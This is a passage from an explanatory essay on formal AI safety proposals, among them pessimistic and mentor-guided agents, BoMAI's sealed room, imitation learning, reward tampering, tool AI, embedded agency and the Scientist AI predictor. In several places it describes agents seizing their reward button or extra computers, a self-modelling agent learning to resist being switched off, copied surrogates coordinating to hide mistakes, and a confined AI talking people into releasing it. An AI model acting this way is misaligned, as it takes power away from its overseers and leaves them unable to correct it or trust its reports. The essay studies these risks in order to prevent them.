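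The prior probably contributed a lot to this result. Mentee started by assuming that each square was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unknown square therefore had a one in four chance of being a trap, which would lose Mentee 30 at every later step, so Mentee had good reason to stay where the mentor had already been. In the warehouse, too, Mentee would go the long way round if it gave X more than a one in four chance of being fatal. The experiment shows that a mentor can replace reckless exploration, but an agent with a more optimistic prior might have fallen into the traps anyway.

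### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built caution into the planning itself. Their pessimistic agent chooses a policy in three steps:

1. It ranks its models of the world by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β, for example 0.95.
2. For each policy, it calculates the value in every one of these models and keeps the lowest.
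3. It prefers the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Before acting, the agent also samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under them. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

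With β = 0.95, the robot has to consider both models of the warehouse, because the first covers only 89 per cent. The worst-case value is then 0 for the short cut and 0.6 for the long way, so the robot takes the long way. With β = 0.8, it would consider only the first model and step on X.

The theorem about new events is more general. Let E be any event that a program could recognise from the history and the latest action, such as "the robot steps on X". Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The prior probability of μ_E is w(μ_E). Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

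1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. This covers its entire life. Either the mentor takes that action or nobody does.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the data cannot change the ratio between their probabilities. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays among the models the agent considers. An action that triggers E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or calls the mentor. A dogmatic prior stops AIXI from exploring in much the same way, but here the designers want that effect, and the mentor can take over when the agent is stuck.

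The proof assumes that the true environment is in the model class and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The class must also contain every model within certain time and memory limits, and the program that recognises E must fit within those limits. But the designers don't have to write that program or even think of E.

This is close to what Hibbard wanted for his second agent but couldn't prove. Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability, the agent's pessimistic calculation gives no instrumental value to an event that has never happened. For example, if no agent has ever seized a data centre, this one will see no benefit in doing so.

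β may have to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true environment has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and μ_E is 10 bits longer, which gives it a prior of 2⁻³⁰. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, 1 − β must be less than about 9 in a trillion. Letting the mentor act alone for a while relaxes this requirement, because the data raise the probability of the true environment. If that probability reaches one half, 1 − β can be about 5 in a million.

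An agent this cautious avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it would be just as unwilling to be the first to mend the boards. The protection also ends for any kind of event the mentor has already caused. If the mentor has caused one power cut, the theorem no longer covers "a power cut happens", although it may still cover "a power cut lasts more than an hour".

The theorem also concerns only the final action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads clearly more than half the time. An observer who tests for a bias is then certain to become 99 per cent sure that the coin isn't fair, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The theorem allows this because the mentor can make the decisive toss. Similarly, an agent might create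 a situation in which an innocent choice by the mentor causes a disaster. The theorem rules this out only if β is high enough to cover the earlier event of creating that situation.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes, and nobody could run the agent with a large class of models.

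### An adviser who avoids traps

A guarantee that an agent will eventually match its mentor is weak if the agent can first enter a state it can't recover from. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so it includes everything the agent loses by getting stuck.

No algorithm can guarantee low regret without help if traps are possible. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with two environments. In the first, action a always earns 1, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, and either action traps it in one of them.

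Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an adviser. In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lower the best reward achievable in the long run, and must take a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some ε. Even a poor adviser can meet these conditions. Someone who picks at random among ten safe levers would qualify with ε = 0.05, and the agent could learn to do much better.

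The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser. It divides time into intervals, and for each one it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the adviser has some chance of taking the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

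Unlike Mentee, this agent can treat the adviser's behaviour as evidence of danger. If a remaining hypothesis implies that X is fatal, it also implies that the adviser never steps on X, so the robot won't either.

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that, if γ is close enough to 1, it is less than

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and t reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. The agent therefore needs help on an ever smaller share of its steps.

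The bound gets much worse as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. If N rises from 10 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the planning horizon has to be about three trillion times longer to give the same bound. The theorem also requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and designers must configure the algorithm for a particular discount factor in advance. The warehouse might meet these conditions. But as Cohen and Hutter point out, an agent in a complex environment rarely sees exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe before may no longer be safe.

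### Copying the demonstrator

An agent can also copy someone instead of learning from rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that learns while it acts and asks for help when its models make different predictions about what the demonstrator would do. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment resets, so that a crashed car, for example, is restored before the next attempt, but the theorems in this paper don't make that assumption.

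The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current probability. It considers a model only if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the considered models assigns to that action. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose the robot has two models of the manager. In the first, she always goes the long way round, and in the second, she takes the short cut on one trip in ten.

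| | Always goes round | Sometimes takes the short cut | What the imitator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Short cut | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the manager | | | 0.1 |

The robot never steps on X, although it knows nothing about the boards. Each time the manager shows it the long way, the second model's probability relative to the first falls by a tenth. If the models start out equally probable and α is 0.001, the robot stops considering the second model after 66 demonstrations, or about 660 trips, and no longer needs to ask.

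If the true model of the demonstrator has prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator always includes it among the models it takes seriously. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

Cohen and colleagues also limit the number of queries. If the imitator's probability of asking at each step is θ and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

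s = A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Since this is finite, queries must become rarer, though they may never stop. The bound is very loose. In the warehouse, it is about 120 billion, while the actual sum is about 0.66.

Their theorem about unlikely events is similarly loose. Suppose a bad event would happen within the first t steps with probability p if the demonstrator made every choice. While the imitator continues to take the true model seriously, the chance that the event happens is at most

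t²s / [L − 3 ln ln(1 + e^(L/3))]³, where L = ln(t²s / 27p)

This approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 trips in the warehouse, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 1 in 10²¹⁴'⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore reassuring about disasters the demonstrator would never cause, but it gives no useful figure for those that are merely rare. Cohen and colleagues call their bounds' dependence on the prior disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

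The imitator did far better than these bounds suggest. In a simulated travel agency, it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, one of whom might insist on Michelin-starred restaurants. A client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching his tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made an average of 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly one recommendation in 25.

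The simulation included the true demonstrator among its roughly half a million models, and the theorems also assume that it is included. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a real person will never match the person exactly. The designers must also set α well below w, whose value they don't know. The theorem about unlikely events requires the environment to respond the same way whoever acts, so it wouldn't cover clients who distrust any recommendation from a machine.

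### A sealed room

An agent that only imitates can't do much better than the person it copies. To do better, it needs another measure of success, such as a reward, but then it has an incentive to take control of whatever provides the reward. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) tried to remove that incentive.

Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI plans only for the reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are final, so taking over a power station, for example,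 would earn it nothing.

A mentor takes over from BoMAI for whole episodes, with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, provided that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy.

But BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it may get this wrong. It could model the reward as the number the operator enters, or as the number that ends up in the computer's memory, including any later change. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the history equally well. Under the second model, BoMAI could expect to benefit from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory. Sealing the room is therefore not enough if the agent's model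 allows outside events to affect its reward.

Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such models with a special prior. Between episodes, a program can use unlimited memory to compute what has happened in the outside world. During an episode, each extra bit of memory multiplies the program's prior by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.01, a program that needs three more bits starts out a million times less probable. A program has to produce each reward during the episode, so if the reward depends on later events outside, the program has to compute those events using the penalised memory. A program that models the outside world as frozen until the door opens can avoid using that memory.

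The safety theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption. This is about models in which the episode's rewards depend on effects of BoMAI's actions outside the room. The assumption is that any such model, if it is accurate enough about what BoMAI observes, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. If the assumption holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

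The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took successful neural networks for ten standard reinforcement-learning tasks and compared the width of each network's largest layer with the number of variables needed to describe the task. The tasks had between 2 and 24 variables, and the networks were between 8 and 1,600 units wide. Larger tasks generally had wider networks, but two versions of a walking task, each with 24 variables, had networks of 400 and 1,600 units. The networks also had to perform the tasks, so their width is only an indirect measure of the memory needed to model a task. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They suggest comparing tasks where one world contains the whole of the other, which would be much closer to the comparison required for the theorem.

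A severe penalty also lowers the prior of the true environment if that environment needs much memory, in which case BoMAI might need its mentor for longer. The theorem also applies only in the long run. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), gives only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI has become harmless. One is that the mentor could teach BoMAI early on that nothing after the door opens affects its reward.

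BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and adjust the system. That seems too optimistic when people act on an answer before discovering the mistake. If the operator leaves with a convincing but wrong cancer treatment, patients may die before anyone notices.

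### What the reward refers to

BoMAI's two models of reward are an example of a wider problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't tell from its observations whether a reward represents something in the world or is itself the goal.

Suppose the warehouse manager presses a button to reward the robot whenever a parcel arrives. She means the reward to show that she is pleased with the delivery, but the robot may conclude that she was pleased by sending the reward. Nothing it observes can refute this. More deliveries won't help, since both explanations predict a reward for each one. If the robot presses the button itself and receives a reward, that will seem to confirm that deliveries don't matter. The robot then has a reason to take control of the button and keep the manager away from it.

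Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none to grow food. One response is to design agents that don't satisfy those assumptions.

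The 2022 paper discusses several ways of avoiding the problem, including short planning horizons, imitation and risk aversion, and sets out the main concerns about each. Two of its three authors had helped design BoMAI, the imitator and the pessimistic agent, and evidently didn't regard these approaches as finished solutions.

The pessimistic agent has perhaps the most direct defence against tampering with the button. If nobody has ever tampered with it, doing so would be a new event, and a high enough β would probably stop the agent from causing it. The imitator has no reward to take control of, and wouldn't touch the button if its demonstrator never did.

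### Mentors and surrogates

Mentors, like Hibbard's surrogates, supply actions that the learner should not have to choose for itself. In both cases, the proofs rely on the assumption that the mentor or surrogate is safe. This assumption is easier to accept for a mentor, who can be an experienced person, than for a surrogate, which is a machine.

A mentor can avoid some dangers without recognising them. In the paper on Mentee, Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions because it would never occur to them. A mentor who chooses the actions therefore only has to behave normally, while a supervisor who vetoes an agent's bad ideas would have to notice that the sequence was dangerous.

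However, the agent can hand over control in a situation the mentor would never have got into. A pilot who always flies well clear of storms may not know what to do when the autopilot hands back the controls in the middle of one. Surrogates avoid this problem because they act throughout and deal with situations they got into themselves.

Hibbard's learner also has to accept whatever history the surrogates provide, while these agents can ask for help when they are uncertain. The paper on BoMAI suggests that as requests become rarer, one mentor could in principle serve many agents, whereas Hibbard's design needs a separate surrogate for each person.

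Neither a mentor nor built-in caution fills the gaps left in the history by actions that cautious agents avoid. Suppose the mentor never pulls lever c on the control panel with three levers. The imitator and Kosoy's agent will probably never pull it either, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't. Mentee might pull it and black out the district if c seems safe under its prior. If the agents leave c alone, the district keeps its power, but a model-only learner that studies their history will still have to judge c by which program is shorter.

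## Does the proof hold for a learner that is part of the world it models?

Hibbard's proof describes a mathematical function that turns a history into a program. A real learner would be a computer with limited memory and time, in a building that is part of the world it models. The limits cause the more immediate problem, because they force the learner to choose what to compute.

### The cost of an exact search

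A 1,000-bit program is only about as long as 125 characters of text, but there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ bit strings of that length or shorter. If a trillion computers had each tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have finished the programs of up to 137 bits, or about 17 characters.

Adding computers barely extends the search, since doubling their number adds one bit in the same time and multiplying it by a million adds only 20. Hibbard concedes that any convergence of λ(h) to the true program of our universe is "purely theoretical", because the universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times in a trillion years. The Planck time is an extremely short unit of time used in physics. A trillion years contain about 6 × 10⁶² of them, which is fewer than the number of possible settings of a panel of 209 on-off switches.

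A real learner therefore has to approximate. Hibbard suggests giving the programming language built-in functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes. A program's length includes its calls to these functions but not their definitions. If a law takes 500 bits to write out and 10 bits to call, each program that uses it once becomes 490 bits shorter, and a search that starts with short programs reaches that program much sooner. The choice of functions also changes which program is most probable. If the engineers include a function for buying and selling but none for grief, the learner will need more evidence before it models people as grieving.

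### When choosing what to compute becomes planning

The simplest approximate search tests programs in order of length, starting with the shortest, and returns the best one it has found when time runs out. That program may be much worse than λ(h), but Hibbard's argument against extra actions still holds because the search never predicts the effects of anything it does.

Many practical searches make small changes to a good candidate and usually keep the changes that raise its score. Such a search uses scores it has already calculated, so it doesn't need forecasts either.

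A more capable search might estimate what each computation would achieve and run the most promising one. This is planning, with computations as the actions. Suppose the search estimates a 50 per cent chance of finding a better program on its own machines, and a 51 per cent chance if it also takes over a hospital's computers. If only the final score counts, it will take over the hospital's computers.

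The search could do so only if its options included a way to reach those computers. A search that can only choose between testing candidate A and testing candidate B has no such option. But if the search can write and run new code to speed itself up, it can do whatever that code can do, such as send messages over a network. Engineers could disconnect the network, but the hospital's safety would then depend on that precaution and not on Hibbard's proof.

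A search might also acquire resources without planning to. For example, it might use fifty helper programs to propose candidates, give each an hour of computing time, and replace the worst helpers with altered copies of the best. Suppose one helper has a bug that leaves its processes running after its hour is up. The extra time helps it find better candidates, so the search copies the helper along with its bug. After many rounds, most of the helpers may be running past their hour, and any alteration that gains them more time will spread too.

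This kind of selection can favour behaviour that the learning rule itself doesn't reward, as Krueger and colleagues found with population-based training. Strict limits on each helper's time and memory would remove this advantage, but selection could still favour a helper that plans if planning finds better models within those limits.

### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

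In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user. Karnofsky thought even a very intelligent AI could work as a tool, since practically all existing software can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had earlier argued that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He said it has to plan how to acquire knowledge, find good answers among an enormous number of bad ones, and improve its own code until it is powerful enough to do so. Karnofsky found this vague and said it didn't address the comparison with modern software.

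Route planning supports Karnofsky's position. A common method adds the distance already covered to a junction and the straight-line distance from there to the destination, then explores the junction with the lowest total. If one junction is 5 km along with 20 km to go, and another is 12 km along with 10 km to go, the program explores the second. It has a goal in the sense that the destination guides what it computes next, but its only options are junctions on a map, so having a goal in this sense gives it no way to take over a data centre and no reason to do so.

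Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a program that has to model a whole society than for one that plans a route. Straight-line distance is a good guide when searching for a route, but nobody has an equally good guide for finding programs that describe a society well. A system that could find them would probably have to invent methods, test them and decide which deserved more computing time. This is much more like doing research than planning a route, and more computers would help with it.

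Karnofsky answered a similar worry about data by suggesting that a tool that needed more data could explain why and propose how to collect them, leaving people to decide whether to do so. Once experience had shown that it was safe, people could let the tool skip some of their checks. He also thought that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Engineers could treat computing power the same way. The learner could report that ten times more memory would help, and they could decide whether to supply it.

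This works if a request is the only way the learner can get more memory. But Karnofsky's distinction concerns what a system does with its answer, and the search for that answer can itself be dangerous. The two sides are partly discussing different machines. A shortest-first search shows that prediction doesn't require a motive to acquire resources, but nobody has shown that a search good enough to model a society could work without planning.

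*Tools versus agents* raises a later objection, about the tool's answers. It describes a tool that proposes killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. People would stop following the plan after the first few deaths, so it would fail. A tool that looks for successful plans would therefore favour ones that people couldn't stop, or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. Its plans would also use every available resource, including the tool itself.

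Hibbard's learner avoids this objection because it ranks programs as explanations of the past, not as plans for people to follow. It also prints its program without a user-friendly explanation. This makes the output safer to produce but harder to use, since no human could make sense of a million-bit program unaided. A second system that wrote the explanation would need its own safety argument.

### Learning what a bigger computer is worth

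In chapter 8 of his book, Hibbard considers how limited resources affect an agent that acts. Such an agent can't use the planning equations to determine how much a bigger computer would help, because it would have to use its smaller computer to work out what it would calculate on the bigger one.

Hibbard's solution is a self-modelling agent, which learns the value of its actions from experience:

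1. For each past action, it adds up the utility that followed, counting later utility for less. It scales the total so that it can compare short and long periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant utility of 0.5 gives a value of 5 whether the period is 3 steps or 300.
2. It writes a new history that pairs each action with its value.
3. It finds the most probable program for this new history.
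4. It uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If good results have followed past memory upgrades, the agent can predict that another upgrade would be valuable without simulating how it would use the memory. Hibbard gives the example of chess, where a program's rating rises predictably with how many moves ahead it searches, so programmers can estimate an improved program's rating before building it.

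Hibbard also worries about rivals with more computing power. He ran software experiments with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player that can predict its opponent always wins. In the experiments, winning increased an agent's memory and losing reduced it. Over a wide range of settings, one agent eventually acquired all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices could make the contest stable, so Hibbard gives the self-modelling agent the option of acting at random.

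The complete design has three stages. In the first, the model-only learner reports its model of the world. In the second, the self-modelling agent takes over, but its designers force experiences on it, including upgrades, random actions, damage and acts of self-protection, so that it learns how each affects the value of what follows. In the third, the agent chooses its own actions.

The forced lessons could be dangerous. If, on a winter night, the designers remove half the memory of the agent that runs the electricity grid, homes may go cold. The agent would correctly learn that damage to itself harms people and that protecting itself helps them. It could then have a reason to resist an engineer who wanted to switch it off, unless its lessons had included shutdowns that helped people. Hibbard refuses to build self-protection into the agent because it might then treat people as threats. He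 wants it to protect itself only when this serves human values, but whether it learns to do this depends on its experiences and on how well it models those values.

Hibbard proves much less about this agent than about the model-only learner. The chapter's proposition concerns an ideal agent that chooses both its next action and the policy it will follow afterwards. If switching to another policy were strictly better than keeping its own, the other policy would at some later point have to outperform the best choice available to the agent. This is impossible because the agent always makes the best choice. If it changes policy only for a strict improvement, it will therefore never switch.

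The proof assumes that the agent has enough resources to evaluate its equations exactly, and that the environment affects it only through observations. The self-modelling agent satisfies neither condition. It also learns values from the past instead of planning ahead, and it may act at random. Hibbard says the proposition doesn't apply to this agent. He recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it, and he thinks it very unlikely that ethical properties of the whole proposal can be proved.

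None of this extends the earlier proof to a model-only learner with limited resources. The self-modelling agent acts, and the model-only learner in the first stage still has to find λ(h).

### A record that the world can change

A learner inside the world also has to store its history there, and the stored record it reads can change after the events are over. If someone deletes every blackout from the grid's record, the learner will accurately report the most probable program for a grid without blackouts.

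Hibbard describes work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who studied environments that can alter an agent's memory and concluded that an agent can't always be certain whether its memory has changed. Hibbard suggests keeping secret keys in a small secure memory and using them to check the rest. He notes that protecting the secure memory would be an instrumental action. The model-only learner can't take such actions, so people would have to protect the memory.

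A learner that makes repeated reports faces another difficulty, even if nobody reads them. February's history may include the electricity that the learner's building used during January's search. To predict this exactly, a candidate program might have to reproduce the search. But if candidates have a memory limit, the learner needs more memory than that limit, because it has to run the largest candidates while remembering the best one so far. No candidate has enough memory to reproduce the search step by step, so the truth-in-class assumption may fail.

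For a power meter, "about three megawatts during a search" is probably accurate enough. The omission matters more if the learner's calculations affect something people care about, or if the approximation has to predict another powerful learner.

Orseau and Ring's framework for space-time embedded intelligence, also from 2012, removes the boundary between agent and environment entirely. The agent is a program that the world runs. At each step, the world produces the next version of the agent, which may be the same program, a damaged one or nothing useful at all. Write πₜ for the version at step t. The value of a sequence of versions is then

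value(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ × u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + value(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

where the sum covers every possible next version, ρ is the probability that the world produces it, u is the utility and γₜ₊₁ is a discount. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value, among those below a maximum length.

A learner that doesn't act can't be separated from its effects in this framework, because its electricity use, heat and report are all part of what happens when the world runs it. If the designers define utility as finding the best model of a finished history, the highest-valued initial program could be a planner that seizes more computers for the search, rather than Hibbard's learner. The learner's safety then depends on the designers choosing a particular method instead of asking for whichever program gets the best result.

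The framework gives no way to calculate ρ, which would require knowing how the universe works. Hibbard therefore doubts that the framework can be the basis of a solution. It is useful for stating the problem but guarantees nothing about a learner, whether or not the learner acts.

### Predicting actions as well as observations

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who doesn't think the game is simulating him. They studied a simple modification called joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole record, so each hypothesis has to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations.

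This changes which hypotheses gain weight. Suppose there are two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. One program predicts every observation correctly but gives the two actions even odds, and another predicts every action correctly but gives the two observations even odds. If the programs start with equal weight, AIXI favours the first by 1,024 to 1 after ten steps. Joint AIXI still weights them equally, because each has predicted ten events correctly and given even odds on ten others. Under joint AIXI, a program that predicts the agent's actions well can therefore keep as much weight as one that predicts the environment well.

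Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail even in an environment that just copies the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the whole run of correct observations tends to zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's ordinary mixture can't fail this way, because if it gives the copying program a prior of one in a million, it always gives the whole run a probability of at least one in a million.

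However, no program can compute the troublesome sequence of actions, and the theorem assumes that an adversary chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that, in deterministic environments, a small correction makes the mixture's probability for the correct next observation tend to 1 whatever the actions are. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The correction divides each probability by their sum, so 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

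These theorems are about prediction, so they can apply to a learner that leaves the actions to surrogates, but none of them concerns unintended actions. Hibbard's learner avoids the failure because its candidate programs take actions as inputs and don't have to predict them. A learner that did predict them should avoid it too if the surrogates were ordinary programs in a computable world, because its hypotheses would then include the true process behind the whole record and the usual convergence theorem would apply. AIXI is worse off because its own actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers.

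Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, which was developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). It gives the hypotheses access to an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so it can model a world that contains agents like itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement.

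### Universes that contain the predictor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle to study agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a universe that includes the agent. Under the truth-in-class assumption (called a "grain of truth" in the paper), the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the universe is not ergodic and other agents in it are also learning.

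The condition is hard to meet because the hypotheses must include a universe containing the agent that considers them. Meulemans and colleagues construct a universal agent that meets this condition, with a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones.

The convergence result could in principle also cover a learner that only predicts and reports, if its hypotheses include the universe that contains it. But the result applies to a Bayes mixture, whereas Hibbard's learner reports a single program, and no ordinary computer can run the universal version of the mixture. The result also limits only prediction errors, not what a search might do to get more computing power.

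The framework's other main results are about agents that plan and that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that takes the other's choice as given will refuse, because refusing scores higher whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates.

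This could be a problem for Hibbard's surrogates. He keeps them apart, but surrogates that reasoned this way could coordinate without exchanging messages. If they were copies of one program and scored better whenever their supervisors overlooked mistakes, each might hide its own mistakes, expecting the others to do the same.

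## Can a trained neural network be a model learner that does not act?

Nobody can search through all the programs that might describe a society, but engineers can train a neural network on a vast record of what people have written and measured. A neural network is a program with a huge number of adjustable settings, and training changes those settings step by step to reduce a measure of error. This takes far less computation than an exhaustive search, but it does not meet the main condition of Hibbard's proof. Training produces a network that predicts well rather than the best possible one, and nobody knows in detail how the network reaches its answers.

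The Scientist AI is the main current attempt to build a harmless learner in this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is now developing it.

### Theories and answers

The Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The answers should match those of a Bayes mixture, whereas Hibbard's learner outputs a single program.

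Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, whereas a system that answers questions always has some, because people act on what they read. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI, tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often.

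The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the absence of goals. The 2025 proposal gives several reasons to expect none:

- The training objective depends on fixed data and not on anything the system causes in the world.
- The objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring the network closer to it.
- Users can ask about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, which removes self-fulfilling forecasts.
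- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't easily carry out a long plan.

The argument about a single best solution applies to a fully trained network, but no one could complete that training in practice. A partly trained network might answer quite differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers such networks and sets out the design mathematically. The design centres on a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

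### Sorting facts from claims

Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, who sometimes lie and usually want to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues suspect that these models also learn to imitate the lying and the desire to stay alive.

The proposed remedy is to label the data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as something a particular person or organisation said. For example, the data would state as fact only that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true.

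It does this with the help of an Explainer, which proposes hidden facts that might explain the records. Suppose three engineers write that a power line is sound, a fourth writes that it is cracked, and the voltage dips every cold night. A language model learns to predict the next email, whereas the Predictor should learn to give "the line is cracked" a high probability, because a crack would explain both the dips and the fourth email. Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations.

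But the network might treat "the line is cracked" as meaning "an engineer would call the line cracked". Bengio and colleagues argue that a real crack explains more of the data, and more simply, than an engineer's opinion does, but they list this as an assumption that needs testing. They suggest checking whether answers stay consistent when someone rephrases or translates a question. They give no finished algorithm for labelling the data and report no trained Predictor. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because it requires a network trained only on labelled data.

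### Training with no stake in the outcome

Trying to predict accurately can itself give an agent a motive to influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes sure of it by playing badly for Brazil.

The 2026 design therefore forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Training may penalise it for misjudging how depositors would react to a newspaper's forecast, but not for causing or preventing a bank run. If several forecasts would each be accurate once published, ordinary program code outside the Predictor chooses between them using rules that people can inspect. For instance, it could choose the forecast that would keep the bank open.

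Taken strictly, the ban would stop a company from replacing a Predictor because it did badly in use, although the company may add later observations to the data for a new training run. Most companies would find this hard to obey. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training suggest that the ban matters.

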